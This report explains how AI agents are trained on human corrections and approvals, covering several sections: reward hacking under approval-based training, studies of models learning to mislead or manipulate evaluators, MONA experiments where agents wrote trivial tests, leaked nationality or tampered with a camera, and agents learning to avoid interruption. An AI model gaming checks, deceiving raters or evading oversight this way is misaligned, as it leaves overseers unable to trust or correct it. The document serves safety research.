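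When Kongsilp judged attempts by their true outcome, the shopping model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. Kongsilp then had a separate AI model infer approval from the reactions of simulated users. That model counted polite thanks after a failed attempt, such as "thank you so much for trying", as approval. In three of five runs, the shopping model trained on one to three of these failed attempts on the first night, and its score fell to between 0 and 3.

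A stricter reader that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict kept four of five runs at 53 to 60 for two weeks. By day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although their lessons had stayed mostly correct. Kongsilp suggests there were too few lessons. On a customer-service benchmark where the simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had done the job, 80% of the approved attempts had failed.

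These are very small models, and in the web shop they mostly learned to complete a purchase at all. The danger still applies to an accountant who tries to judge carefully. In the earlier example of a hard step, about 30% of the outputs the accountant approved were wrong. Training would help most on hard steps, but approvals are also least reliable there, so it would be worth checking a sample of them a second time before training.

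### Treating each intervention as a penalty

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) lets a robot learn from an overseer who notices mistakes but corrects them badly. The step just before each intervention gets a reward of −1, and all other steps get 0. If the overseer takes over for a few steps, the robot can learn from those too, but the method doesn't assume they were good.

In simulations, programs acted as the overseer. The table compares RLIF with HG-DAgger, which imitates the overseer's actions during takeovers. A score of 100 equals the performance of a reference expert.

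| Task | Overseer's own score | HG-DAgger | RLIF | RLIF with random interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | about 90 | 73 | 88 | 43 |
| Turning a pen | about 10 | 29 | 64 | 28 |
| Walking | about 110 | 54 | 109 | 107 |
| Walking | about 20 | 12 | 103 | 19 |
| Hopping | about 110 | 80 | 109 | 94 |
| Hopping | about 15 | 25 | 108 | 75 |

With a weak overseer, the imitator stayed weak, while RLIF often outperformed the overseer many times over. The last column shows that much of this depended on the timing of the interventions. The programs used a separate measure of how well the robot was doing to decide when to intervene, and this measure could be far better than their own actions. When Luo and colleagues made it less accurate, the results got worse. So the experiment supports learning from an overseer who acts badly, provided the overseer judges the robot's performance well.

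RLIF was used to train a real robot while a person intervened. After six rounds, or about 20 minutes, the robot inserted a peg into a tight hole in every test attempt. In the cloth-unfolding task, it reached 95% success after seven rounds.

An accountant who notices at step 11 that step 4 was wrong should penalize step 4. RLIF would penalize the step just before the interruption, and training would have to trace the error back to step 4. Rewarding an agent for avoiding interventions can also teach it to avoid being noticed, which the next section discusses.

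### How much a verdict on each step adds

OpenAI's 2023 paper *Let's Verify Step by Step* tested how useful verdicts on single steps are in mathematics. People marked each step of model-written solutions, and one model learned to predict those marks. The other learned only from whether final answers were right. Each then ranked many solutions to new problems, and the researchers checked how often its top choice had the right answer.

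The model trained on step marks did better throughout, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports a gain of about 8%. The test measured how well a model picks out finished solutions, not how well an agent learns from verdicts. OpenAI also noted that nobody knew whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

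Two years later, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), proved that learning from results need not be much harder. The idea is easiest to see in a task with two steps and two options, A and B, at each. If the totals are 2 for AA, 1 for AB, 1 for BA and 0 for BB, the totals alone show that A is worth one point more than B at either step. In general, a learner can look for step scores that add up to the observed total in every run. With high probability, the error in judging a new policy by these scores is at most of order

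H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

H is the number of steps, n the number of runs in the data, |R| the number of candidate sets of step scores, and δ the chance that the bound fails. C measures *coverage*. It is the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, of how often the new policy reaches the situation and takes the action to how often that combination appears in the data. Step verdicts need good coverage too, so Jia and colleagues conclude that step verdicts have no large statistical advantage.

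The theorem leaves out several things that matter for an agent:

- **Length.** "No harder" ignores factors that grow as a power of H. To keep this bound constant, the number of runs has to grow with H³, so doubling the length of a task means eight times as many. The true requirement may be lower.
- **Shared situations.** The proof relies on different runs passing through the same situations. A language model's context contains everything so far, so two runs that differ at step 1 never share a context again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for language models that generate text token by token, C then has to cover whole runs. If a new model is twice as likely as the old one to take the right action at each of 20 steps, the ratio for the whole run is 2²⁰, or about a million.
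- **Exploration.** The main theorem concerns data that somebody has already collected. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that when a learner gathers its own data, there can be an exponential gap between feedback on results and feedback on steps.
- **Honest totals.** The total in the theorem is the true sum of the step scores. The theorem has no place for an agent that games the visible total, as in the example of the miscellaneous account.

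The theorem also doesn't account for how much human time is needed or for harm done during the task. Both are reasons to judge steps even if the model would learn just as well from results.

An agent learns least from results when it almost never succeeds. Many training methods have the model attempt a task several times and reinforce the better attempts. If every attempt fails, there is no better attempt to reinforce. The invoice agent gets 36% of its batches right, so eight attempts at a batch all fail only 3% of the time. With 60 steps per batch, it would get 5% right, and all eight attempts would fail 69% of the time.

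*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) trains on step scores from an AI model only when every attempt at a mathematics problem is wrong. When some attempts are right and others wrong, it trains on the results. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose by about 20% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 12% for a model with 7 billion. Agrawal and colleagues restrict the step scores because the scoring model was unreliable on hard problems, where it gave many right solutions low scores. When they trained on the combined step scores instead of the results, the scores rose but the answers didn't improve. This suggests saving the accountant's step verdicts for the kinds of batch that the invoice agent nearly always fails.

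### Keeping corrections as notes

A note can carry a correction into later tasks without any training. In *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections*, Zha, Cui and colleagues built DROC, a system that does this for a robot arm. A person interrupts the robot to say what is wrong, and GPT-4 works out whether the comment concerns the plan or the movement. After the task, GPT-4 turns the exchange into a short note, such as "Robot only has one hand". On a new task, GPT-4 picks out the notes that seem relevant.

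In tests of movement, three of the researchers corrected the robot, and they needed fewer corrections each time it repeated "open the drawer" or a similar task in a new arrangement. In tests of planning, new tasks needed between 0 and 0.67 corrections on average, depending on the kind of note, while a version that reused old plans without extracting notes needed 1 to 1.5. These numbers are only a rough indication, because each of the seven scenarios had just three trials.

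Notes fail when the harness applies them too widely. A note on gripping a drawer by its knob doesn't help with a drawer that has a horizontal handle, even though the instruction, "open the drawer", is the same. DROC therefore also compares pictures of the objects. Other notes go out of date, as "White shelf is full" does once somebody clears the shelf.

An agent can also have the right note and ignore it. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected 142 corrections that one user had given coding agents over about two months. It then measured how often six models followed the same preferences in 19 new tasks built to test them.

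| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No notes | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules | 54.0% |
| All the rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules, with a check on whether the agent had followed them | 70.1% |

Agents sometimes repeated a rule in their plans and then broke it. Most of the improvement came from checking the work against the relevant rules, and picking out those rules made little difference. In a larger test with simulated users, the full system again reduced violations. In one case, the agent broke rules in 39.2% of its responses with the full system, compared with 55.5% when GPT-5.6 Sol was given the relevant rules as text. Task scores hardly changed.

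TellOnce stores each rule with its scope, conditions and exceptions. It doesn't store instructions meant for a single task, and it leaves a rule inactive if the meaning is unclear. For payment 3318, a note in this form might be:

> Customer: Harlow Ltd only. Don't match a payment to an invoice dated after it unless there is evidence of an advance payment. Source: accountant's rejection, payment 3318. Review in six months.

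Without the first sentence, the agent would apply the rule to customers who regularly pay in advance.

The accountant can delete a note, and the next session starts without it. TellOnce can also revise a rule when the user gives new feedback. It removes a rule only when the user explicitly retracts it, and it lets current instructions override stored rules. Zhou and colleagues tested revision mainly in controlled checks of that component, not over long use with changing preferences.

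To remove a correction trained into the weights, the developer has to go back to an earlier version of the model and train again without it. Kongsilp kept the original model fixed and put everything the model learned into a small add-on. This makes going back easy, but restoring an earlier version of the add-on also discards whatever else the model has learned since. A note with a check is safer for a rule that may change.

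Deleting a note doesn't reverse the ledger entries the agent made while using it, or remove those entries from training data. The harness should therefore record which notes were in the context at each step, so that the accountant can find the entries to review.

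## What approval of single steps teaches the model about its overseer

Training on an overseer's verdicts teaches the model which outputs the overseer accepts. Most of these are right, but some are errors the overseer missed, and training makes those more common too. AI models, programs or simulated users gave most of the approvals in the experiments below. Real people took part only in some of the studies of chatbots and question answering.

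### How training selects for convincing errors

In the re-run example, the invoice agent gets the hard step wrong 80% of the time. The accountant approves 27% of its outputs for that step, and about 30% of those approvals are mistaken. If the developer trains the agent on the approved outputs, what it learns depends on why the accountant misses errors.

The accountant may miss wrong matches by chance, approving each one with a probability of 10%. Or they may catch every error except one kind that they always approve, such as a match to a different invoice from the same customer for the same amount. If this kind makes up a tenth of the errors, the accountant catches 90% of errors in both cases. Suppose they also reject 5% of right matches in both.

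The table shows the share of outputs that are right and the share that the accountant approves, on the assumption that after each round of training the model produces exactly the mix of outputs that the accountant approved in the round before.

| | Errors pass by chance | One kind of error always passes |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% right; 27% approved | 20% right; 27% approved |
| After one round | 70% right; 70% approved | 70% right; 96% approved |
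| After two rounds | 96% right; 91% approved | 69% right; 97% approved |
| After three rounds | 99.5% right; 95% approved | 68% right; 97% approved |

If the accountant misses errors at random, each round removes most of those that remain. But if one kind of error is convincing enough to pass every time, the first round removes all the errors the accountant can see, and the convincing kind makes up about 30% of what remains. Its share then rises slowly, because the accountant sometimes rejects a correct match but never rejects this kind of wrong one. The accountant's catch rate has fallen from 90% to zero, although they are as careful as before.

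The company can't detect the errors from the approval rate, because after three rounds the accountant approves more outputs from the model that is right 68% of the time than from the one that is right 99.5% of the time. Checking the approved matches again won't help if the same person looks at the same evidence. The company would need to get different evidence for a sample of them, for instance by asking customers which invoice they meant to pay.

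There is a limit to how far one round can move the model. Let π(y) be the probability of output y before training, A(y) the chance that the overseer approves it, and a the overall approval rate. The approved outputs then have the distribution

q(y) = π(y) · A(y) / a

Since A(y) is at most 1, no output can become more than 1/a times as likely. The usual measure of the shift, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(q(y)/π(y)) over the approved outputs, so it can't exceed ln(1/a) nats. At an approval rate of 27%, these limits are 3.7 times and 1.3 nats, so an error that the model makes once in 10,000 outputs stays rare after one round.

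Over several rounds, the factors multiply and the nats add up. The later rounds in the table add almost nothing because the accountant approves nearly everything by then. But if the accountant were strict enough about everything else to keep the approval rate at 27%, seven rounds would raise the limit to more than 9,000 times, enough for the rare error to become common. Reinforcement learning updates the model after every batch of attempts, so it can amount to many such rounds.

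### Models trained to win approval

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* describes a 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it concluded that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding the behaviour in check. It withdrew the update within days. OpenAI had made several changes at once, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. The company's routine tests had looked good, although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

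Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Some learned to manipulate users into giving good ratings. When only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else. If two accountants oversee the same agent and one is easier to convince, averaging the agent's behaviour over both may hide its manipulation of that one.

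The study closest to the accountant's situation is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). People had a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers were right, before and after the model was trained on signals that stood in for human approval. Training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. People approved wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming tasks.

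The verdicts can already contain the bias. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and models trained to predict their preferences sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

These studies concern whole answers. With an agent, an early step can also change how the overseer judges later ones. Training on the total score of a run then rewards the agent for early steps that lead the overseer to score later ones higher.

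### Judging a step before its results are known

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to remove that reward. Karnofsky, in *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, sets out a procedure along these lines:

1. The model thinks about what to do next, up to a time limit, and proposes a step.
2. Usually, the harness carries out the step and nobody trains on it.
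3. At random moments, the overseer pauses the run before the step happens, and the model generates several alternatives.
4. The overseer looks closely at the reasoning and rates how good each alternative seems, without knowing how it would turn out.
5. The developer trains the model on the ratings, and the run continues.

The update in the last stage applies only to what the model did since the previous step, so the new rating neither rewards nor penalizes earlier steps.

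Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the model to choose step i so as to maximise

rᵢ + γ·rᵢ₊₁ + γ²·rᵢ₊₂ + …

Here rᵢ is the reward for step i, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces all the later rewards with the overseer's forecast, vᵢ, of how useful the step will be:

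rᵢ + vᵢ

Training rewards each step only for the approval it receives, but the overseer considers later steps when deciding what to approve. The agent can therefore still learn to prepare for those steps, as long as the overseer can see why the preparation is useful.

Suppose the invoice agent begins by writing the checklist that a program will later use to score its matches. The accountant rates a thorough checklist 0.8 and a lax one 0.6. The agent would then earn 12 points with the thorough list and 18 with the lax one. Under ordinary reinforcement learning with γ = 1, the totals are 12.8 and 18.6, so training favours the lax list even though the accountant rated it lower. Under MONA, only the ratings of 0.8 and 0.6 count for this step, so training favours the thorough list.

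Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent an incentive to influence every later situation and reward, while MONA limits that incentive to the current situation, its reward and its approval. Under MONA, the agent can still gain by making a checklist look more thorough than it is, but not by making later matches easier to pass.

### Three tests of MONA

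The paper tests MONA on three artificial tasks, designed so that ordinary training would lead to undesired behaviour. A fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash judged the first step in the coding and loan tasks, and a program calculated the approval in the grid game, so no human overseer took part. In each of the coding and loan tasks, MONA and ordinary training received the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

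| Task | What the approval covers | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then the program | Whether the tests are correct, but not how much they cover | Trivial tests and poor programs | Varied tests and better programs |
| Summarise a loan application, then decide on it | Whether the summary mentions nationality | Near-perfect score, by using nationality | About 0.4, the best possible without nationality |
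| Push one box into a hole under a camera | How well the move fits the intended behaviour | 7.7% intended behaviour, 91.5% tampering | 99.9% intended behaviour, no tampering |

In the coding task, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning got the higher measured reward but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. After about 500 training steps, it answered a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, with a list already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model sorted the list. The researchers had told both models to act as bad programmers because Gemini was otherwise too good at these problems to improve, and they think the instruction affected how the models learned.

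In the loan task, a right decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1. The researchers had made the applicant's nationality a perfect guide to the right decision, although the model was not supposed to use it. Cash flow indicated the right decision in 70% of cases, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's summaries conveyed nationality indirectly, while penalties for mentioning it stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, this model's score fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not. An overseer who tracked approval of the summaries would have seen no difference between the two models.

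The grid game allowed longer runs. The camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked its view could collect a second reward. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated the percentages in the table from data that the original researchers released. Farquhar and colleagues also started one agent from a policy that always tampered with the camera, and MONA trained the tampering away, so the method does more than keep the agent from discovering the trick.

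The approval has to predict a step's result rather than measure it. In one variant of the loan task, a separate, fixed model made a decision from each summary, and the result served as the approval. The agent learned to write summaries that steered the fixed model's decisions according to nationality, so the original problem returned. In the grid game, counting a few later rewards made tampering more common, but it also helped the agent finish the task when the approval was unreliable.

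Heath replaced the exact values in the original game with approval that a program had learned from examples. The best run showed no tampering, but the agent did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations had a single run. As Heath points out, an agent that rarely achieves anything also has little chance to tamper, so the lack of tampering is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

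### What MONA leaves unsolved

MONA does not address a single step that looks better than it is. In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that the agent in the coding task sometimes wrote a program tailored to the individual tests, which needs no preparation in an earlier step. They consider this kind of problem easier to detect and less dangerous than a multi-step plan. The convincing invoice match is a single-step error, though, so MONA would leave it at 30%.

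Smaller steps limit how much the agent can do between verdicts, but they require more verdicts. A commenter on the blog post asked whether the agent would simply learn to please its judges. One reply gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant table, whose overseer carelessly approves a click on "Menu". At the next step, the overseer sees the wrong page and approves going back. The mistake wastes only a little time, but an overseer who didn't recognise the page as wrong would not correct it.

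The same reply recommends showing the overseer the immediate result of an action, such as the page that opens. For the invoice agent, it seems reasonable to show the accountant the ledger entry that a match produces without basing the training verdict on whether the batch balances 16 steps later. The accountant can still use the balance to find mistakes in the current batch.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* for showing evaluators simulated consequences before they judge advice, because advice that merely sounds good can mislead people who don't yet know its results. Farquhar and colleagues think this remedies flattery in single answers but brings back the danger of plans over several steps. Which problem matters more depends on whether the agent's steps can influence later judgments.

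MONA can also lower performance, because the agent has no incentive to find a good move whose value the overseer can't see. The paper's example is move 37 in one of the Go program AlphaGo's 2016 games against Lee Sedol, a move that baffled experts at first but turned out to be brilliant. If the approval reflects what an expert could still achieve after each step, perfect training still produces an agent that earns at least as much task reward as the expert. In early 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead.

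### Byrnes and Karnofsky on whether the method is worth its cost

The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes examined the proposal before it was called MONA. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, he agrees that it solves the intended problem. Without it, an agent might benefit from a small harmful side effect that nobody notices, be rewarded for it, and do more of the same. Judging proposals before anyone carries them out prevents this. The method does train the model to make proposals look better than they are, but Byrnes accepts Karnofsky's view that this is not the kind of habit that leads to catastrophe.

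Byrnes's main objection is that the auditor doesn't know the project well enough. An agent designing an aircraft might propose asking the bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper steel. Only someone who knows the design and some metallurgy can tell whether that is an excellent idea. The auditor also has to recognise the useful proposal among a thousand or a million similar ones, because the agent's only reason to choose it is that the auditor would prefer it. Byrnes thinks a good enough audit could come close to redoing the project.

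This objection applies most to occasional audits of long projects, where somebody checks one step in the middle of a run of several hundred without already having most of the context. An accountant who follows all 20 steps of a batch already has most of it.

Byrnes sees a particular difficulty with steps that gather information. For example, an agent working on laser sensors might say it is unsure about a safety standard and propose to buy a copy for $225. If it already knows the answer, the purchase is a waste, but the auditor can't see what it knows. Training then favours questions that seem informative to the auditor over questions that would resolve the agent's own uncertainty. With a language-model agent, the overseer can check whether the answer is already in the context, but can't search the model's weights in the same way.

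Byrnes also doubts that the method prevents dangerous goals. To predict what an auditor will approve, a model has to predict consequences, because the auditor cares about them. A model with long-term aims of its own may therefore do as well in audits as one that aims only for approval. Training can't distinguish the two until they behave differently, and by then it may be too late to correct the model. Byrnes says his assessment assumes future systems built mainly around reinforcement learning and may not hold for language models.

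Karnofsky claims less for the method than Byrnes first thought. He says the benefit is that training doesn't selectively reinforce dangerous behaviour, and he doesn't offer it as a way to contain a system that already has dangerous aims. He concedes that goals could still generalise wrongly, but in a passage Byrnes quotes, he calls this "noticeably less likely" than trouble from rewarding the pursuit of unintended outcomes.

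They also disagreed about where the protection comes from. Byrnes imagined an agent that breaks into a website to read a textbook before it proposes its first step. The auditor sees a better proposal and rewards it, which also rewards the break-in. Byrnes concluded that the method works only if the agent has no access to the outside world while it thinks. Karnofsky replied that audits can cover the agent's unrestricted actions too, and that only the generation of alternatives during an audit needs restricting. In either version, nobody should train on a proposal if the agent prepared it using actions that no overseer could have examined. For the invoice agent, every query to an outside system should therefore count as a step that the accountant may be asked to judge.

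These replies address the risk more than the possible loss of useful work. It is an empirical question how much an agent can do when it gains nothing from good steps its overseer can't recognise, and MONA's three small tasks provide little evidence about it.

### Whether the agent learns to avoid interruptions

Correcting an agent also changes the runs it learns from. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying earns more reward, but when it rains, a person stops the robot and brings it indoors. The robot may learn to stay inside, because the interruptions make outdoor work look less rewarding than it is.

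They asked which learning rules avoid this. Suppose the invoice agent can investigate an unclear payment, which is worth 10 points if it finishes, or make a guess, worth 6. The accountant stops half the investigations to deal with something more urgent, and a stopped investigation earns nothing. Two standard learning rules value the decision to start investigating differently:

- **Q-learning** uses the best action available at the next step. Continuing is worth 10 and stopping 0, so starting is worth 10.
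- **Sarsa** uses the action that actually comes next, including one that the accountant forces. Half the time this is worth 10 and half the time 0, so starting is worth 5 on average.

The Q-learning agent keeps investigating, while the Sarsa agent learns to guess. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted again. Standard Sarsa doesn't, but their modified version does. The agent must still finish often enough to learn what finishing is worth, so the chance of an interruption can approach certainty only slowly.

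The proofs for these two rules cover simple learners that keep returning to the same limited set of situations, and a language model's context hardly ever repeats. But the distinction between the rules is still useful for training on corrected runs. Many methods for training language-model agents score the run that happened and adjust all of the agent's steps based on that score. They resemble Sarsa in this respect, and they can go wrong in two ways.

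If interrupted batches score lower, training discourages whatever led the accountant to step in, including good work that looked unusual. Methods such as RLIF apply this penalty on purpose. Leaving out everything after the interruption doesn't remove the penalty if the missing steps are scored as zero.

If the accountant's repairs raise the score, training can reward the model's mistakes. The model then learns that such errors are harmless, which is true only while somebody repairs them. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by withholding credit from the faulty step.

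Scoring each step by its own verdict, as MONA does, avoids both effects, because neither a later interruption nor a later repair changes the score of an earlier step. Imitating a supplied correction also avoids them if the agent's own steps are masked. With either method, the agent learns nothing from the interruption itself, so it has to learn about its mistake from the verdict or the correction.

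The choice of steps to judge can bring the problem back. If the accountant examines only suspicious-looking steps and the developer counts the rest as approved, training rewards the model for looking unremarkable. Karnofsky's random audits avoid this. The accountant can still intervene wherever the current batch needs it, but the developer should train on verdicts from randomly chosen steps and leave out unexamined ones.

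## How much human time to spend, and on which response

An overseer's time is limited, so it helps to estimate how much of it each response and each check takes. People did the checking in most of the studies below, and exceptions that used an AI reviewer or a trained program are noted.

### What each response costs

Suppose the accountant needs c minutes to judge an output and m minutes to write the correct one, and a re-run succeeds with probability s. On average it takes 1/s re-runs to get a right output, so re-running costs c/s minutes. That is cheaper than writing the answer as long as

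s > c/m

A retry adds e minutes for the explanation. If the explanation raises the chance of success to s′, and the accountant writes a new one after each failure, the average time is (c + e)/s′ minutes.

The numbers here are only an illustration. A verdict takes one minute, an explanation two, and writing the answer ten.

| Response | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|
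| Re-run | 20% | 1/0.2 = 5 |
| Retry with an explanation | 75% | (1 + 2)/0.75 = 4 |
| Supplied correction | 100% | 10 |

The order depends on s, the success rate of re-runs. If re-runs succeeded half the time, they would take two minutes of human time on average, while even an explanation that always worked would take three. With these figures, an explanation can't save time over re-running once re-runs succeed more than a third of the time.

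The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Suppose instead that re-runs succeed 40% of the time on half of the rejected steps and never on the other half. The average success rate is still 20%, but the accountant now has to give up at some point and write the answer. The accountant spends an average of 9 minutes per rejected step with a limit of one re-run, and about 8.6 with a limit of two or three, so re-running saves less than a minute and a half instead of five minutes.

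It also assumes accurate verdicts. If the accountant catches 90% of wrong outputs and rejects 5% of right ones, as in the earlier examples, the comparison changes again:

| Response, repeated until approval | Average minutes | Approved outputs that are wrong | Cheaper than writing the answer if an undetected error costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run | 3.7 | 30% | 21 minutes |
| Retry with an explanation | 4.1 | 3.4% | 175 minutes |

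Re-running now looks faster than before only because the accountant stops as soon as they miss an error. The last column divides the minutes saved by the added chance of an error, assuming the accountant's own answers are always right. Lijo (2026) calls this ratio the break-even defect cost in *Counting the Bandages*. If a wrong match takes an hour to sort out later, the accountant should explain the mistake or write the answer rather than re-run the step.

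OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of this calculation to whole tasks. It estimates how long professionals would take if they reviewed a model's output, asked for another when it was unsatisfactory, and finally did the work themselves if none was good enough. In Lijo's restatement of the figures for GPT-5, a 2025 model, a task took 404 minutes by hand, a review took 109, and 61% of outputs failed. Trying again is worthwhile if more than 109/404, or 27%, of outputs pass, and 39% did. The estimated speed-up was only 1.12 to 1.39 times. A better model would fail less often, but as long as a review takes 109 minutes, no model can make the work more than about 3.6 times as fast.

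*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 38% said they work without the agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the task themselves.

### Time saved later

If the model learns from a correction, or the harness stores it as a note, some later corrections become unnecessary. The full cost of a response is then

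minutes now − (repeats prevented × minutes each repeat would have cost)

In the illustration, supplying the answer takes six minutes more than a retry, and each repeat of the mistake would require another four-minute retry. Supplying the answer therefore saves time overall if it prevents at least two more repeats than the retry, which may also prevent some.

A single correction rarely prevents many later mistakes. The FlowCorrect robots described earlier needed ten corrected runs for each hard case. That effort can be justified for a mistake that comes up every week, but not for an odd payment that will never recur. Microsoft warns in its design guidance that repeated correction can take users more effort than doing the task themselves. It recommends that the system learn from corrections, and that designers consider letting users switch off a feature that often needs correcting.

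### How many steps to check

Suppose the company will let the invoice agent work uncorrected once it gets 90% of its 20-step batches fully right. If errors are independent, each step must be right with probability 0.9^(1/20), an error rate of about 0.5%.

The accountant can test this on randomly chosen steps. If the true error rate is q, the chance of finding no errors in n steps is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/q. After n checks without an error, the accountant can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below

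3/n

Lijo credits this rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For the invoice agent, it requires about 570 checks with no errors found, or nine and a half hours at a minute each. Reviewing 29 complete batches takes nearly the same number of checks and gives the same assurance without assuming that errors are independent.

The test is strict, and an agent that only just meets the target will pass one time in 20. To have an even chance of passing, an agent needs an error rate of about 0.12%. If the accountant finds one error, they need about 900 checks in total to reach the same conclusion, or about 1,200 if they find two. Missed errors also weaken the result. An accountant who overlooks a random 10% of errors needs about 630 clean checks, and no number of checks will reveal a kind of error that they always overlook.

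The count has to restart when the model changes, because the earlier checks measured the old model's error rate. A new model can be better on average and still get some invoices wrong that the old one got right. Changing the instructions, tools or stored notes, or training the model on the accountant's corrections, can also introduce such errors.

The count of clean checks also restarts when the agent gets a new kind of task. Suppose invoices in foreign currencies begin to make up a tenth of the steps, and the agent gets 5% of those wrong. Those errors add half a percentage point to the overall error rate, roughly doubling it, even though the agent hasn't changed. So Lijo limits the conclusion from clean checks to "this kind of task".

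After a change of model, the harness can replay the steps the accountant has already checked with the new model, so that the accountant reviews only the outputs that differ from the approved ones. This saves some work in invoice matching, where there is usually one right answer. But the replayed steps cover only situations the old model reached, so the accountant also needs to check some steps from the new model's own batches.

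Passing the test doesn't make every later check a waste. A check pays for itself if

q × 0.9 × (D − 4) > 1

Here D is the number of minutes lost to an undetected error, 0.9 is the accountant's catch rate, 4 is the number of minutes it takes to correct the error by a retry, and 1 is the number of minutes the check takes. (Mistaken rejections would add a little time.) At an error rate of 5%, checking is worthwhile if an undetected error wastes more than 26 minutes. At 0.5%, the threshold is 226 minutes. The accountant might then stop checking ordinary matches but continue to check payments to suppliers.

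A small random sample is also worth keeping. If the accountant checks one random step per batch and the error rate goes back up to 5%, they will find the first error after 20 batches on average. By then the agent will have made about 20 wrong entries.

Underestimating the error rate wastes more time than overestimating it. In a worked example from Lijo's model, finding an error takes five minutes on average and an undetected one wastes ten hours. A worker who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes per task at first but loses about 34 minutes overall. One who believes they are ten times more common loses 7 minutes. Lijo also tested an AI reviewer on briefs with nine figures each. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was told the true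 rate.

### Who decides when a person looks

The overseer can watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong, as in HG-DAgger, the driving method described earlier. This uses the overseer's judgement but takes up all of their attention. Alternatively, the agent can ask for help, or the harness can bring in the overseer on a schedule.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, measure the burden on the person as

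B = C · (L + I)

C is the number of times the person takes over, L is the time lost in switching to the agent's task and back, and I is the average length of a takeover. If the accountant loses five minutes whenever they break off other work, ten separate one-minute verdicts take an hour, while ten verdicts in one sitting take 15 minutes. The harness should therefore collect questions and present them together when the agent can work on unrelated invoices in the meantime.

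ThriftyDAgger trains robots that ask for help. The robot hands control to a person when the situation is unfamiliar, meaning several models trained on slightly different data choose different actions, or when it is risky, meaning the robot estimates a low chance of completing the task. The person sets how often the robot should ask, such as at 1% of time steps, and the system adjusts its thresholds to match.

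Ten people each supervised three simulated robots that had to thread a ring over a cylinder. When it was up to the robots to ask for help, the participants played a card-matching game between requests. With HG-DAgger, they had to watch the robots the whole time.

| Method | Who decides | Takeovers | Human actions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Person | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – |
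| SafeDAgger | Robot | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robot asks for help; with HG-DAgger, the person decides when to step in. ThriftyDAgger needed a quarter fewer takeovers, and the robots completed 80% more tasks. But letting the robot ask doesn't always save effort. SafeDAgger, which asks when it predicts that its action would differ from the person's, interrupted people twice as often as they would have stepped in themselves, and the robots completed fewer tasks.

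In a separate training experiment, a robot trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, against 57 for HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger involved fewer takeovers per successful run (0.88 against 1.49), but they were much longer, so the person performed 44 actions per run instead of 20. By the burden formula, ThriftyDAgger took less of the person's time only if each switch took at least as long as about 38 actions. The formula leaves out the time HG-DAgger's supervisor spends watching, and counting it would favour ThriftyDAgger.

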